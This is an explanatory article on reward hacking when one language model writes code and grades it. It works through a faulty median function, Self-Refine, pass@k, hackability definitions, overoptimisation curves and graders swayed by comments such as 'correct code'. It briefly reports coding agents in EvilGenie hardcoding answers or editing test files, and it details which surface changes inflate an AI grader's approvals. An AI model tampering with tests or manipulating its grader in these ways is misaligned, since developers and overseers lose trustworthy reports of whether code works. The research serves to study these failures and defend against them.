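# Reward hacking when one model writes code and grades it

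## How a model comes to grade its own code

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure, or while making it worse. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by rewarding what it does. Researchers now also use it for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A developer can ask one such model to write a program, grade it, and then revise it in light of the grade. The model is then both the *generator*, which writes the code, and the *grader*, which scores or accepts it. (Research papers also call the grader an evaluator, judge, critic or monitor.) This cycle is a *self-grading loop*, and it saves the cost of a human reviewer. But the grades can rise because the code looks better, even if the program works no better than before or works worse.

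Suppose the task is a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the numbers are in order, and for a list of even length it is the average of the two middle values. The model's first draft looks like this:

```python
def median(a):
    b = sorted(a)
    return b[len(b) // 2]
```

For the list 1, 5, 9 the function returns 5, which is right. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, and the right answer is 2.5. When the developer asks for a grade out of ten, the model gives the draft a 6, with the comment that it lacks documentation and that `a` and `b` are poor names. The revision follows the advice:

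```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
    # Put the values in order, then pick the middle one.
    ordered = sorted(values)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    return ordered[middle]
```

This version gets a 9. It still returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and a test of that list, hidden from the model, fails both times. The docstring (the description in triple quotes) does a little harm, since a reader who trusts it has less reason to check the code.

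Comments, names and layout are *surface features*, properties of the code's text that do not change what the program does. *Functional correctness* is whether the program does what the task asks. The grade rose by three points between the two versions, although the functional correctness did not change and the surface features changed a good deal.

### The loop in Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) is the standard early description of such a loop. It used a single model for every role and changed only the prompt, leaving the model's weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged.

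1. The developer supplies a task, *x*.
2. Under a first prompt, the model writes a draft, *y*₀.
3. Under a second prompt, the model reads the task and the current draft *y*ₜ and writes feedback, *f*ₜ. The feedback can include a numerical score.
4. A stopping rule looks at the feedback and at the number of rounds so far. The loop ends if the feedback signals that nothing is left to fix, or when it reaches the limit, which was four rounds at most.
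5. Otherwise the model gets a third prompt, along with the task and the earlier drafts and feedback, and writes the next draft, *y*ₜ₊₁. The loop returns to step 3.

None of these five steps runs the program. The model produces the feedback by reading the code, and that feedback guides the revision and can end the loop. If the model overlooks lists of even length at step 3, no other step checks for them.

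Two of the tasks in *Self-Refine* involve code, and they measure success very differently. In the optimisation task, the model is given a program that works but runs slowly, and has to make it faster. The task comes from *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Madaan, Shypula and colleagues, 2023), which scored a method by the percentage of 1,000 test programs it optimised. A rewritten program counted only if it passed all of its five to ten unit tests, which are small automatic checks that run the program on a given input and compare the output with the right answer. It also had to run faster than the original by more than chance would explain, over 25 runs of each version.

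A single direct attempt optimised 9.7% of the programs. Two rounds of revision raised that to 10.4% without feedback and to 15.6% with the model's own feedback. Self-criticism therefore helped here, as measured by running time and a set of tests, both outside the revision loop.

The readability task asks the model to make a program easier to read. It measures the share of variable names that are meaningful, the number of comments per line, and how far the code is divided into functions. Madaan and colleagues treated readability as separate from correctness, so none of these measures involves running the code. The revised `median` would score higher than the first draft on names and comments while returning the same wrong answer, so a gain on this task doesn't show whether the code works.

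### What the grader sees, and what its grade does

A developer can arrange self-grading in several ways, and much of the later evidence applies to only one of them.

When a model grades a draft in the *same conversation*, as in Self-Refine's revisions, it sees the earlier drafts, the earlier complaints and its own attempts to answer them. In a *fresh context*, the developer opens a new conversation and supplies only the task and the code. The model still misses whatever its training left it unable to notice, but it no longer sees the history. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a judge inside the running dialogue with a copy that saw one text at a time, using essays instead of code. They were looking for what they call *in-context reward hacking*, in which the grader's scores rise during a conversation while quality stagnates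 or falls, without any change to the model's weights.

The model can also *write tests*, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and a computer checks the program against them. Unlike scoring, this method runs the code, but the expected outputs still come from the model. A model that calculates the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 as 3 instead of 2.5 will write a test that a program with the same error passes.

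Finally, developers can use the grades to *train the weights*, by rewarding the model for programs it scored highly or by training it further on those programs. A mistaken grade in training can change how the model writes code for future tasks, whereas one in a conversation affects only the program being graded.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often criticise and revise a draft within a single reply, so the loop may not be visible. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies on improving model-written code and found none that compared this internal revision with an explicit loop on readability, efficiency or security when both use the same amount of text. Results from explicit loops may therefore apply only partly to current models.

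### How researchers check whether the program works

Researchers usually measure functional correctness with *hidden tests*, which neither the generator nor the grader sees and which serve no other purpose. The tests are hidden because a generator that can see a test can write code for that test alone. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the best-known collection, HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

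The *pass rate* is the share of tasks whose program passes all of its tests. One failure sinks the program, so `median` counts as wrong even though it handles every list of odd length. Papers often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task passes. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the standard formula. If a model writes *n* programs for a problem and *c* of them are correct, then for that problem

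$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. The fraction is the chance that *k* programs drawn from the *n* are all wrong. With ten programs of which three are correct, pass@5 is about 0.92, whereas pass@1 is just 3/10. Pass@1, the pass rate with one attempt per task, is the figure closest to what a user experiences.

Hidden tests are also incomplete. If every test of `median` used a list of odd length, the faulty function would get full marks. This happens in practice. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) compared HumanEval with HumanEval+, which adds roughly 764 tests to each problem, and found that pass@1 for the same programs was up to 19.3% lower on HumanEval+. "Correct" in this literature means "passed these tests", so a small difference in pass rate is less reliable when there are few tests.

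### Proxy scores and reward hacking

A self-assigned grade is a *proxy score*, a measurable number that a loop optimises in place of what people want. People want a function that returns medians, but the loop can use only the grades of 6 and 9. A pass rate is also a proxy, but measuring it requires running the program.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy is open to abuse. Write *J* for the score that a way of behaving, π, can expect. A proxy and the true objective are *hackable* if there exist two ways of behaving, π and π′, such that

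$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ raises the grade but makes the code worse. Suppose a third version of the function has the single-line body `s = sorted(a); n = len(s); return (s[n//2] + s[(n-1)//2]) / 2`. It is ugly, but it returns the correct median for every non-empty list. If the grader gives it a 5 and gives the neat but faulty version a 9, a loop that follows the grades will replace a working function with a broken one.

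The definition is strict because it requires the true score to fall. Pan and colleagues also count cases where the grade rises while quality stays the same, and the opening example is reward hacking only in this wider sense. The wider sense suits self-grading loops better, because a developer who takes the move from 6 to 9 as progress is wrong whether quality falls or stays the same.

### Grading errors, drift and tampering

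A wrong program can end up with a high grade for quite different reasons, and people often use "reward hacking" for all of them.

The simplest failure is an honest grading error, in which the grader reads the code, misses the fault and approves the program. This is called a *false acceptance*, and it can happen with a single program graded once. *Self-Refine* reports an example from mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, and the loop gained almost nothing on those problems. The grader could not find the errors, even though nothing had pushed the solutions towards ones it would approve.

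Drift requires repeated grading. Each grade may be only slightly off, but a process that revises code repeatedly, or picks the best of many candidates, keeps whatever the grader overrates. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern from earlier reinforcement-learning experiments, in which the proxy and true scores rise together for a while, then the true score collapses as the proxy keeps rising.

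Kadam saw a milder version in code graded by analysis tools instead of a model. The procedure sampled several candidate programs, set aside those that failed the visible tests, and kept the one with the lowest weighted count of issues flagged by the tools. As the number of candidates grew, this count kept falling, but pass@1 on HumanEval+ also fell for two of Google's Gemma models. That result is hard to interpret because the models had probably been trained on HumanEval problems. On programming contests held after their training, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

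Tampering targets the check itself. In the running example, the generator would add a line such as `if values == [1, 2, 3, 4]: return 2.5`, or open the test file and change the expected answer to 3. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment that makes both easy and used it to test commercial coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands. They observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking but concede that the boundary is imprecise, since a suitable scoring rule could in principle penalise every form of tampering. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) cites a finer scheme by Shihab and colleagues, with six categories that separate reward tampering from proxy optimisation.

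False acceptance, drift and tampering require different evidence. A researcher can find a false acceptance by comparing one grade with one test result, but finding drift requires comparing grades with hidden tests across many rounds or many candidates. Tampering shows up in the edits. A case of an agent rewriting a test file is therefore weak evidence on whether a model overrates well-commented code, which is the main concern with self-grading loops.

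### When better style is a real improvement

Comments and clear names are still useful, because programmers read code far more often than they write it from scratch, and someone will have to change `median` one day. Kadam counts naming, structure and documentation under maintainability, a quality separate from correctness, efficiency and security, and cites work by Sun and colleagues in which practitioners put maintainability and readability first.

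Style can carry some information about correctness. Across thirteen current models, Kadam found that those that solved more contest problems also wrote code with fewer maintainability issues, with a correlation of −0.96. But on a set of C# tasks in the same review, the correlation between correctness and structural quality was only 0.075. Tidy code may therefore help a grader distinguish strong models from weak ones, yet be almost useless for judging whether a particular program works.

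The 9 is fair if the developer asked how readable `median` is, but if the developer asked whether it returns the median, the docstring should not have affected the grade. Focusing on style also does damage when the loop keeps revising names and leaves the bug in place, or when a rewrite for appearance breaks working code. Kadam therefore treats correctness as a control, because a technique that improves readability by breaking the program has not improved the code. Many studies lack that control. Among the techniques in the review with a reported gain in the quality they targeted, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower in about a quarter, and researchers did not report it for nearly three in ten.

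## Why optimising a self-assigned score can favour appearance

The argument for expecting a self-grading loop to drift towards good-looking code has four steps.

1. The grader detects only some of the faults that make a program wrong.
2. It also gives credit for appearance, so a well-commented program gets a higher grade than a bare one that behaves identically.
3. Appearance is cheaper to improve. A model can add a docstring to any program in one revision, but it can only fix a bug that it has found.
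4. A grader with the generator's weights tends to miss the errors that the generator makes.

The first three steps are enough to make grades rise faster than correctness. If the fourth also holds, most of the bugs left in the code are ones the grader cannot detect, so more rounds of grading won't help fix them.

Only the first step can safely be assumed. The comparison of HumanEval with HumanEval+ showed that even checks that run the code let wrong programs through. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that this happens more often with weaker models. The other three steps are assumptions that experiments must test. The assumption about how hard repairs are has some indirect support. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models revised code over several rounds. They often fixed syntax errors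 and crashes quickly but struggled with logic errors. However, this compares kinds of bugs with each other, not fixing bugs with writing comments.

It is reasonable for a grader to give some credit for appearance. Stroebl and colleagues checked whether programs followed the prompt's rules on naming, comments and line length. For every model and every measure, wrong programs that had passed the tests followed these rules less well than correct programs did. But once an optimisation loop has tidied every program, tidiness no longer helps the grader tell correct programs from wrong ones.

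### An example with 100 programs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 100 programs and 60 are right. The grader catches 24 of the 40 wrong ones and misses the other 16. It gives 8 points to code that looks right, 4 to code that looks wrong, and up to 2 more for polish.

| Programs | Number | Grade before polishing | Grade after polishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 8 | 10 |
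| Wrong, but look right | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Wrong, and look wrong | 24 | 4 | 6 |

The mean grade starts at (76 × 8 + 24 × 4) / 100 = 7.04. Polishing every program but repairing none raises the mean to 9.04 and leaves the pass rate at 60%. If the loop also repairs 12 of the 24 bugs the grader caught, the mean rises to 9.52 and the pass rate to 72%.

This grader gives 4 points for a repair and at most 2 for polish. Polish still accounts for 2.00 of the 2.48 points gained in the mean score, because the loop polished all 100 programs but repaired only 12. A developer watching the mean would see a difference of less than half a point between a loop that polished every program but fixed none and one that also raised the pass rate by 12 percentage points.

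The pass rate never rises above 84%, however many rounds the loop runs. When it reaches 84%, the loop has fixed all 24 visible bugs and every program has a grade of 10, including the 16 that are wrong.

Even 84% is generous, because it assumes that every repair produces correct code. A loop could instead throw away each rejected program and have the model write another, which might be wrong in a way the grader misses. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for this case. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the chance that the grader accepts a right program, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that it accepts any given attempt is then *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the model makes *N* attempts and the developer takes one of the accepted programs at random, the chance of ending up with a correct program is

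$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

The bracket is the chance that the grader accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The fraction is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and more attempts do not change it. In the example, *p* is 0.6, τ is 1 and *f* is 16/40, so the ceiling is 0.60/0.76, or about 79%.

That figure holds only if all tasks are equally hard, and real tasks are not. Iyengar describes a small Llama model that succeeds in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

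### When rewriting breaks working code

So far the pass rate has only risen or stayed level. It can fall if a rewrite breaks a working program and the grader doesn't notice. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 Java snippets for readability in five successive rounds. The model made large changes in the early rounds, renaming variables and splitting code into more methods, and then settled on a stable version. It broke a small share of the programs in every round.

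Suppose each round of the hypothetical loop breaks three working programs in ways the grader misses and fixes fewer visible bugs than the round before, and all the polishing happens in round 1.

| Round | Repaired | Broken unseen | Pass rate | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 60% | 7.04 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 69% | 9.52 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 72% | 9.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 72% | 9.88 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 71% | 9.96 |
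| 5 | 1 | 3 | 69% | 10.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 66% | 10.00 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 57% | 10.00 |

The grade never falls, but by round 9 the code is worse than the first drafts. A limit of four rounds, as in *Self-Refine*, would have avoided nearly all the damage. Stopping once every grade is perfect would have done the same, but it would have left 31 wrong programs with full marks.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe the same contest between repair and breakage with two probabilities. Call *c* the chance that a right answer survives a round of revision and *r* the chance that a round puts a wrong answer right. (Their names for these are the confidence level and the critique score.) If *A*ₜ is the accuracy after round *t*, then

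$$A_t = c\,A_{t-1} + r\,(1 - A_{t-1}), \qquad A_t \to \frac{r}{1 - c + r}$$

The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. With *c* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.15, accuracy approaches 75%. With *r* = 0.05 it approaches 50%, so a model that starts at 60% becomes less accurate as it revises.

Yang and colleagues estimated both probabilities from a single round, and the resulting curves closely matched the accuracy of eight models over five rounds on benchmarks that included HumanEval. They prompted each revision by repeating the question without giving a grade, so the result applies to rewriting, not to optimising a score. Their theory also holds *c* and *r* constant, so accuracy can only move steadily towards its limit. The pass rate in the table rises and then falls because the repairs run out while revisions keep breaking working code.

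### What makes a proxy hackable

The grade in this example is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because running the loop to round 9 instead of stopping after round 2 raises the mean grade from 9.76 to 10.00 but lowers the pass rate from 72% to 57%. The full definition applies to a particular set Π of *policies*, the technical term for ways of behaving.

Whether a useful proxy can be unhackable depends partly on which policies Π contains. Skalse and colleagues proved that if Π contains every possible policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so useless. If Π is finite, a useful and unhackable proxy always exists, but a given grader may not be one.

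"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates the danger of an incomplete proxy with a cleaning robot and three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have the two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. In this setting, leaving things out is harmless when everything omitted is worth, in total, no more than any single thing the proxy counts. A grader that counts comments and overlooks bugs falls far short of this condition, because bugs matter much more than comments.

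A proxy is hackable if some change in policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee an optimiser will make that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. If the first drafts are the base policy, polishing at a constant 60% is not reward hacking on this definition, and neither is the decline from 72% to 66%, but the 57% at round 9 is.

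### The over-optimisation curves

A developer can't tell from these definitions how much optimisation is too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people to supply the "true" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies, then optimised against a proxy and tracked the true reward.

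They measured the amount of optimisation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Here it compares the answers after optimisation with those the original model would have given. The distance *d* is the square root of this divergence. In *best-of-n selection*, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, which gives

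$$d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}, \qquad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where log is the natural logarithm. *R* is the true reward, set to zero for the original model. The constant α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β sets how quickly that gain erodes. Both depend on the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller β.

The curve rises to a peak at *d* = α/2β and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, or roughly 150 answers, where the true reward is 1. At 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, the true reward would be 0.66. For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model.

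Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. A high proxy score is partly luck, so selecting for high scores partly selects for luck. If luck and quality vary equally, each extra point of proxy score adds only about half a point of quality on average. This makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score, but it can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall in quality, and so most of β, to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may usually be better, until optimisation produces answers so long that the pattern no longer holds.

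These curves need not describe a self-grading loop. Like best-of-*n* selection, a loop leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it revises one program in response to written criticism. That is neither blind selection nor reinforcement learning, and Gao and colleagues list other forms of optimisation as untested. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar effect. No formula gives how far one round of revision moves along the curve, so nobody can say whether four rounds fall before or after the peak. Their proxy was also fixed, whereas a grader in the same conversation reads a longer history each time and may change its standards.

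What does carry over, as Pan and colleagues point out, is the precondition: the loop still optimises an imperfect proxy.

A limit on information may also carry over. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable true reward grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation no longer raises the achievable reward. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises √log *M* by only 40%. Their theorem is about reward models, but a grader that never runs the code is in a similar position, because it gains little information about correctness from one round to the next.

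### Shared blind spots

The 16 invisible bugs set the ceiling in the example, and some may come from blind spots that the writer and grader share. A model that overlooks lists of even length when it writes `median` may overlook them again when it grades `median`, because the same weights produce both the code and the verdict. Pan and colleagues hypothesised that this happened with their essays. Because one model was both author and judge, the same shortcuts would mislead it in both roles, and revision would push the text towards something it misjudged in both. If the grader missed a quarter of other programmers' bugs but 40% of its own, it would miss 16 bugs in the 40 wrong programs instead of 10.

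The best evidence comes from outside programming. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks of logic, mathematics and knowledge. They measured the *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example, this is 79% − 60%, or 19 points. Models gained least when they checked their own answers. Better solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

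Part of this has a more innocent explanation. Qwen3 models already used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check adds little if the first has already removed the errors the model can find. The remaining errors are disproportionately ones it can't find, which is a problem for a self-grading loop even if the model is good at checking.

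Asking the grader several times and taking the majority verdict does not solve the problem. If the grader approves a wrong program on 70% of readings, the program wins a majority of three readings 78% of the time. Iyengar shows that extra votes lower the ceiling on accuracy whenever they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. This happened with real model judges on one mathematics benchmark but not on a set of science questions. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, so some grading errors are common to many models.

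### Why checking can be easier than writing

There is also a serious argument that self-grading can improve the code. A model that can't reliably write a correct program may still recognise an incorrect one, in which case the loop will find and repair its own mistakes. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that writing a solution requires discovering a whole sequence of steps that fit together, while checking one only requires confirming that each step follows.

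*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while remaining very unlikely to produce a right one. It illustrates this with a small model trained to verify Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. That model was trained to verify answers, however, while the grader in a self-grading loop is usually only prompted to do so.

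*Hard2Verify* (2025) also provides direct evidence from mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions to difficult problems, and people judged each step independently. The share of steps on which a model's verdict matched the human one was consistently higher than the share the model had got right. A checker that approved every step would score the same on both measures, because it would agree with people only on the correct steps. The higher agreement therefore shows only that the models caught more incorrect steps than they wrongly rejected correct ones.

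The 100-program example meets the same condition. The generator is right on 60 programs and the grader's verdict is right on 84, so checking is easier than writing, and the loop does repair bugs. But most of the rise in the grade comes from polish, and the loop can't fix 16 of the bugs. The two arguments are compatible unless the grader catches nearly every bug.

How much checking catches depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on knowledge questions, where confirming an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. The literature review in *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no gap between models' ability to generate and verify answers to factual questions, and another in which models were better at generating answers than verifying them.

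Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that the models that wrote the best programs were also the best at picking the correct one of two programs, with a correlation of 0.90 across eleven models. This supports self-checking by strong models in general, but when their own program was faulty and the other was correct, the larger models still chose their own roughly half to three-quarters of the time.

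A program is also harder to check than a Sudoku grid. Anyone can confirm a finished grid by checking its rows, columns and boxes, but a program has to be correct for every possible input. To reject `median`, a grader has to think of a list of even length. Once it has the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and the output 3, spotting the error takes simple arithmetic. Checking is therefore much easier than writing when an external source, such as a test or a crash report, supplies the failing case. This fits the literature that Kadam reviews, in which self-correction works mainly with reliable external feedback. Without it, self-checking works best on slips that the model would not repeat on a second reading, such as a mistyped index. It works worst when the model has misunderstood the task, because a grader with the same weights is likely to misunderstand it the same way.

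## What changes a grader's verdict when the program stays the same

A self-grading loop drifts towards good-looking code only if the grader gives credit for appearance. Researchers can test whether it does by changing a program's text without changing what the program does, then checking whether the verdict changes.

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 2,000 programs that people had submitted to beginner contests on AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they chose 200 problems, each with one correct submission and one that ran but gave wrong answers. They deleted all existing comments, then showed six models the task and one program at a time. Each model had to reason step by step and finish with "correct" or "incorrect", without tests or a reference solution.

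They then repeated the grading with six changes, one at a time:

- a first line with the comment "correct code"
- a comment crediting the program to an expert
- a comment attributing the program to a beginner
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does
- 24 random letters in place of each variable name
- a working function that the program never calls

None of these affects the program's answers. The table gives the percentage of Python programs accepted by OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a grader judged only what the code does, its figures would be the same in every row.

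| Change | GPT-4o, right programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude, right programs | Claude, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 64.2 | 19.3 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 82.8 | 34.7 |
| Expert author | 84.6 | 39.2 | 63.2 | 18.7 |
| Beginner author | 79.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 13.2 |
| False description | 60.5 | 17.5 | 48.7 | 14.5 |
| Random names | 87.3 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 31.0 |
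| Unused function | 77.7 | 32.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 |

Adding a comment with the words "correct code" raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate from 37% to 49%, and Claude's from 19% to 35%. The effect appeared in every model and every language, though its size varied. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B accepted 12% of correct Python programs without the comment and 46% with it. Moon, Hwang and colleagues added two models built for code in the published version (2026). The larger, Code Llama 34B, already accepted 79% of wrong programs without the comment, and accepted 98% with it.

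Comments that attributed the code to an expert had little effect on graders' verdicts, even though they also included a claim that the program worked, usually a longer one than in the comments that did change verdicts.

The comment mostly made the graders more lenient, without making them much worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Averaged over the correct and incorrect Python programs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 71.6%, while Claude's rose from 72.5% to 74.1%. Claude had been rejecting more than a third of the working programs, so leniency corrected some of its errors while adding others. In a loop, a false rejection leads to another round, but a false acceptance can end the loop with the bug still in the code.

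### A loop that stops at approval

Suppose again that a model writes 100 programs and 60 are right, and that the grader has GPT-4o's error rates on Python. It accepts 84.7% of the 60 right programs, which is 50.8, and 36.9% of the 40 wrong ones, which is 14.8. In total it accepts 65.6, and the share of those that are right is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.847}{0.6 \times 0.847 + 0.4 \times 0.369} \approx 77.5\%$$

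When the comment "correct code" is added to all 100 programs, the grader accepts 74.9 of them, and 73.8% of those are right. That is nine more than it accepted without the comment, although the code itself is unchanged, and slightly more than half of the extra approvals are wrong. With Claude's error rates, the comment raises the number accepted from 46.2 to 63.6 and lowers the share that are right from 83.3% to 78.2%.

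A developer who tracks approvals would mistake the rise in approvals for progress. The share of accepted programs that are correct falls by about four percentage points for GPT-4o and five for Claude, which is less than the rise in approvals. More attempts do not undo this drop, because that share is also the ceiling in Iyengar's formula.

Two of the six changes made graders stricter. The comment about a beginner lowered acceptance in nearly every case, and false descriptions lowered it more. If all 100 programs had false descriptions, GPT-4o would accept only 43.3, of which 83.8% would be correct. The accepted code would be more reliable, but GPT-4o would reject about 40% of the working programs.

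A loop that revises for better grades is unlikely to keep changes like these, so the effects in the two directions would not cancel out over several rounds. Moon and colleagues did not run a loop to check this.

The false descriptions also differ from the comments a loop is likely to produce. They made working code appear to do something other than the task, and in one example the grader cited the false comment as fact to justify rejecting a correct program. By contrast, the docstring of the faulty `median` function describes the task correctly above code that fails it. A grader that relies on comments could wrongly accept such code, but none of the six changes tests this.

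### Longer names, longer code and test cases

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) notes that consistent renaming doesn't change what a program does but can change what a reader expects of it. Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names in the Python programs with random strings of 1 to 48 letters and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the results. Single letters made the grader stricter than it was with the original names, but longer strings made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. With 24 letters, it accepted 48.2% of the wrong programs, up from 36.5%.

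Moon and colleagues suggest that long names look sophisticated to the model. Another possibility is that meaningless names make the code harder to follow, so the grader misses the bug. Their examples give this some support. When random names led to a false acceptance, the grader's reasoning was wrong, whereas with "correct code" the reasoning was sound but the verdict contradicted it. But difficulty alone does not explain why single letters, which are just as meaningless, had the opposite effect.

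Adding one unused function had no consistent effect. GPT-4o became stricter with Python programs and Gemini more lenient. Adding more had a clearer effect on Gemini. With eight unused functions, the correct programs were about six times their original length, and Gemini accepted 89.3% of them, up from 79.7%. It also accepted 53.4% of the incorrect programs, up from 36.5%. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

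Making the grader work through specific inputs before it decides is a natural remedy, but it lowered Gemini's accuracy when Moon and colleagues tried it. They had Gemini write at least three test cases from the task description, then trace the program on each one without running it. The grader became stricter, accepting 63.8% of correct programs and 30.3% of incorrect ones, and its average accuracy fell from 71.6% to about 66.8%.

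When the grader wrote tests, the comment "correct code" still raised its acceptance of right programs by 8.1 points, almost the same as without tests. The comment raised acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points, down from 11.7. Across all six changes, the average shift on wrong programs fell from 8.4 points to 4.1. Writing tests made the grader steadier but less accurate, and much of its bias towards approval remained.

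### Labels in the grader's instructions

A running conversation also shows the grader which draft is the revision. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested the effect of such information by adding notes to the grader's instructions while leaving the code unchanged. The grader had to pick the better of two answers to a task, one right and one wrong. The 5,352 pairs covered writing code, repairing code and writing tests. Zhao and colleagues tried eleven notes, each meant to favour the first answer, and also swapped the order of the answers.

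One note described the first answer as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second as the original draft. A grader comparing two rounds of a self-grading loop has similar information. Other notes mentioned a confident tone, agreement with an expert handbook, or a long and detailed response. The graders were two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and a GPT model from OpenAI. The table shows the percentage of the time each grader picked the right program in the code-writing task.

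| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first is right | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, second is right | Qwen3-4B, first is right | Qwen3-4B, second is right | GPT, first is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 44.3 | 67.5 | 75.4 | 80.0 |
| Refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 | 76.7 | 65.5 | 89.2 |
| Confident tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 | 88.9 |
| Expert handbook | 78.1 | 23.9 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 84.2 |
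| Long and detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 | 57.6 | 80.2 | 70.0 |

When a note makes a grader favour the first answer, accuracy rises if that answer is right and falls if it is wrong. The "refined revision" note did this to both Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the supposed revision 87% of the time when it was right and 83% when it was wrong, so its choice followed the label and depended almost not at all on the code. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by about ten points when the first answer was right and fell by about ten when it was wrong.

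The note about a long and detailed response had the opposite effect, making all three graders less favorable to the first answer. But Gemini graded more leniently when Moon and colleagues made the code itself longer. Describing a response as long and actually making it longer can have different effects, so a developer can't infer one from the other.

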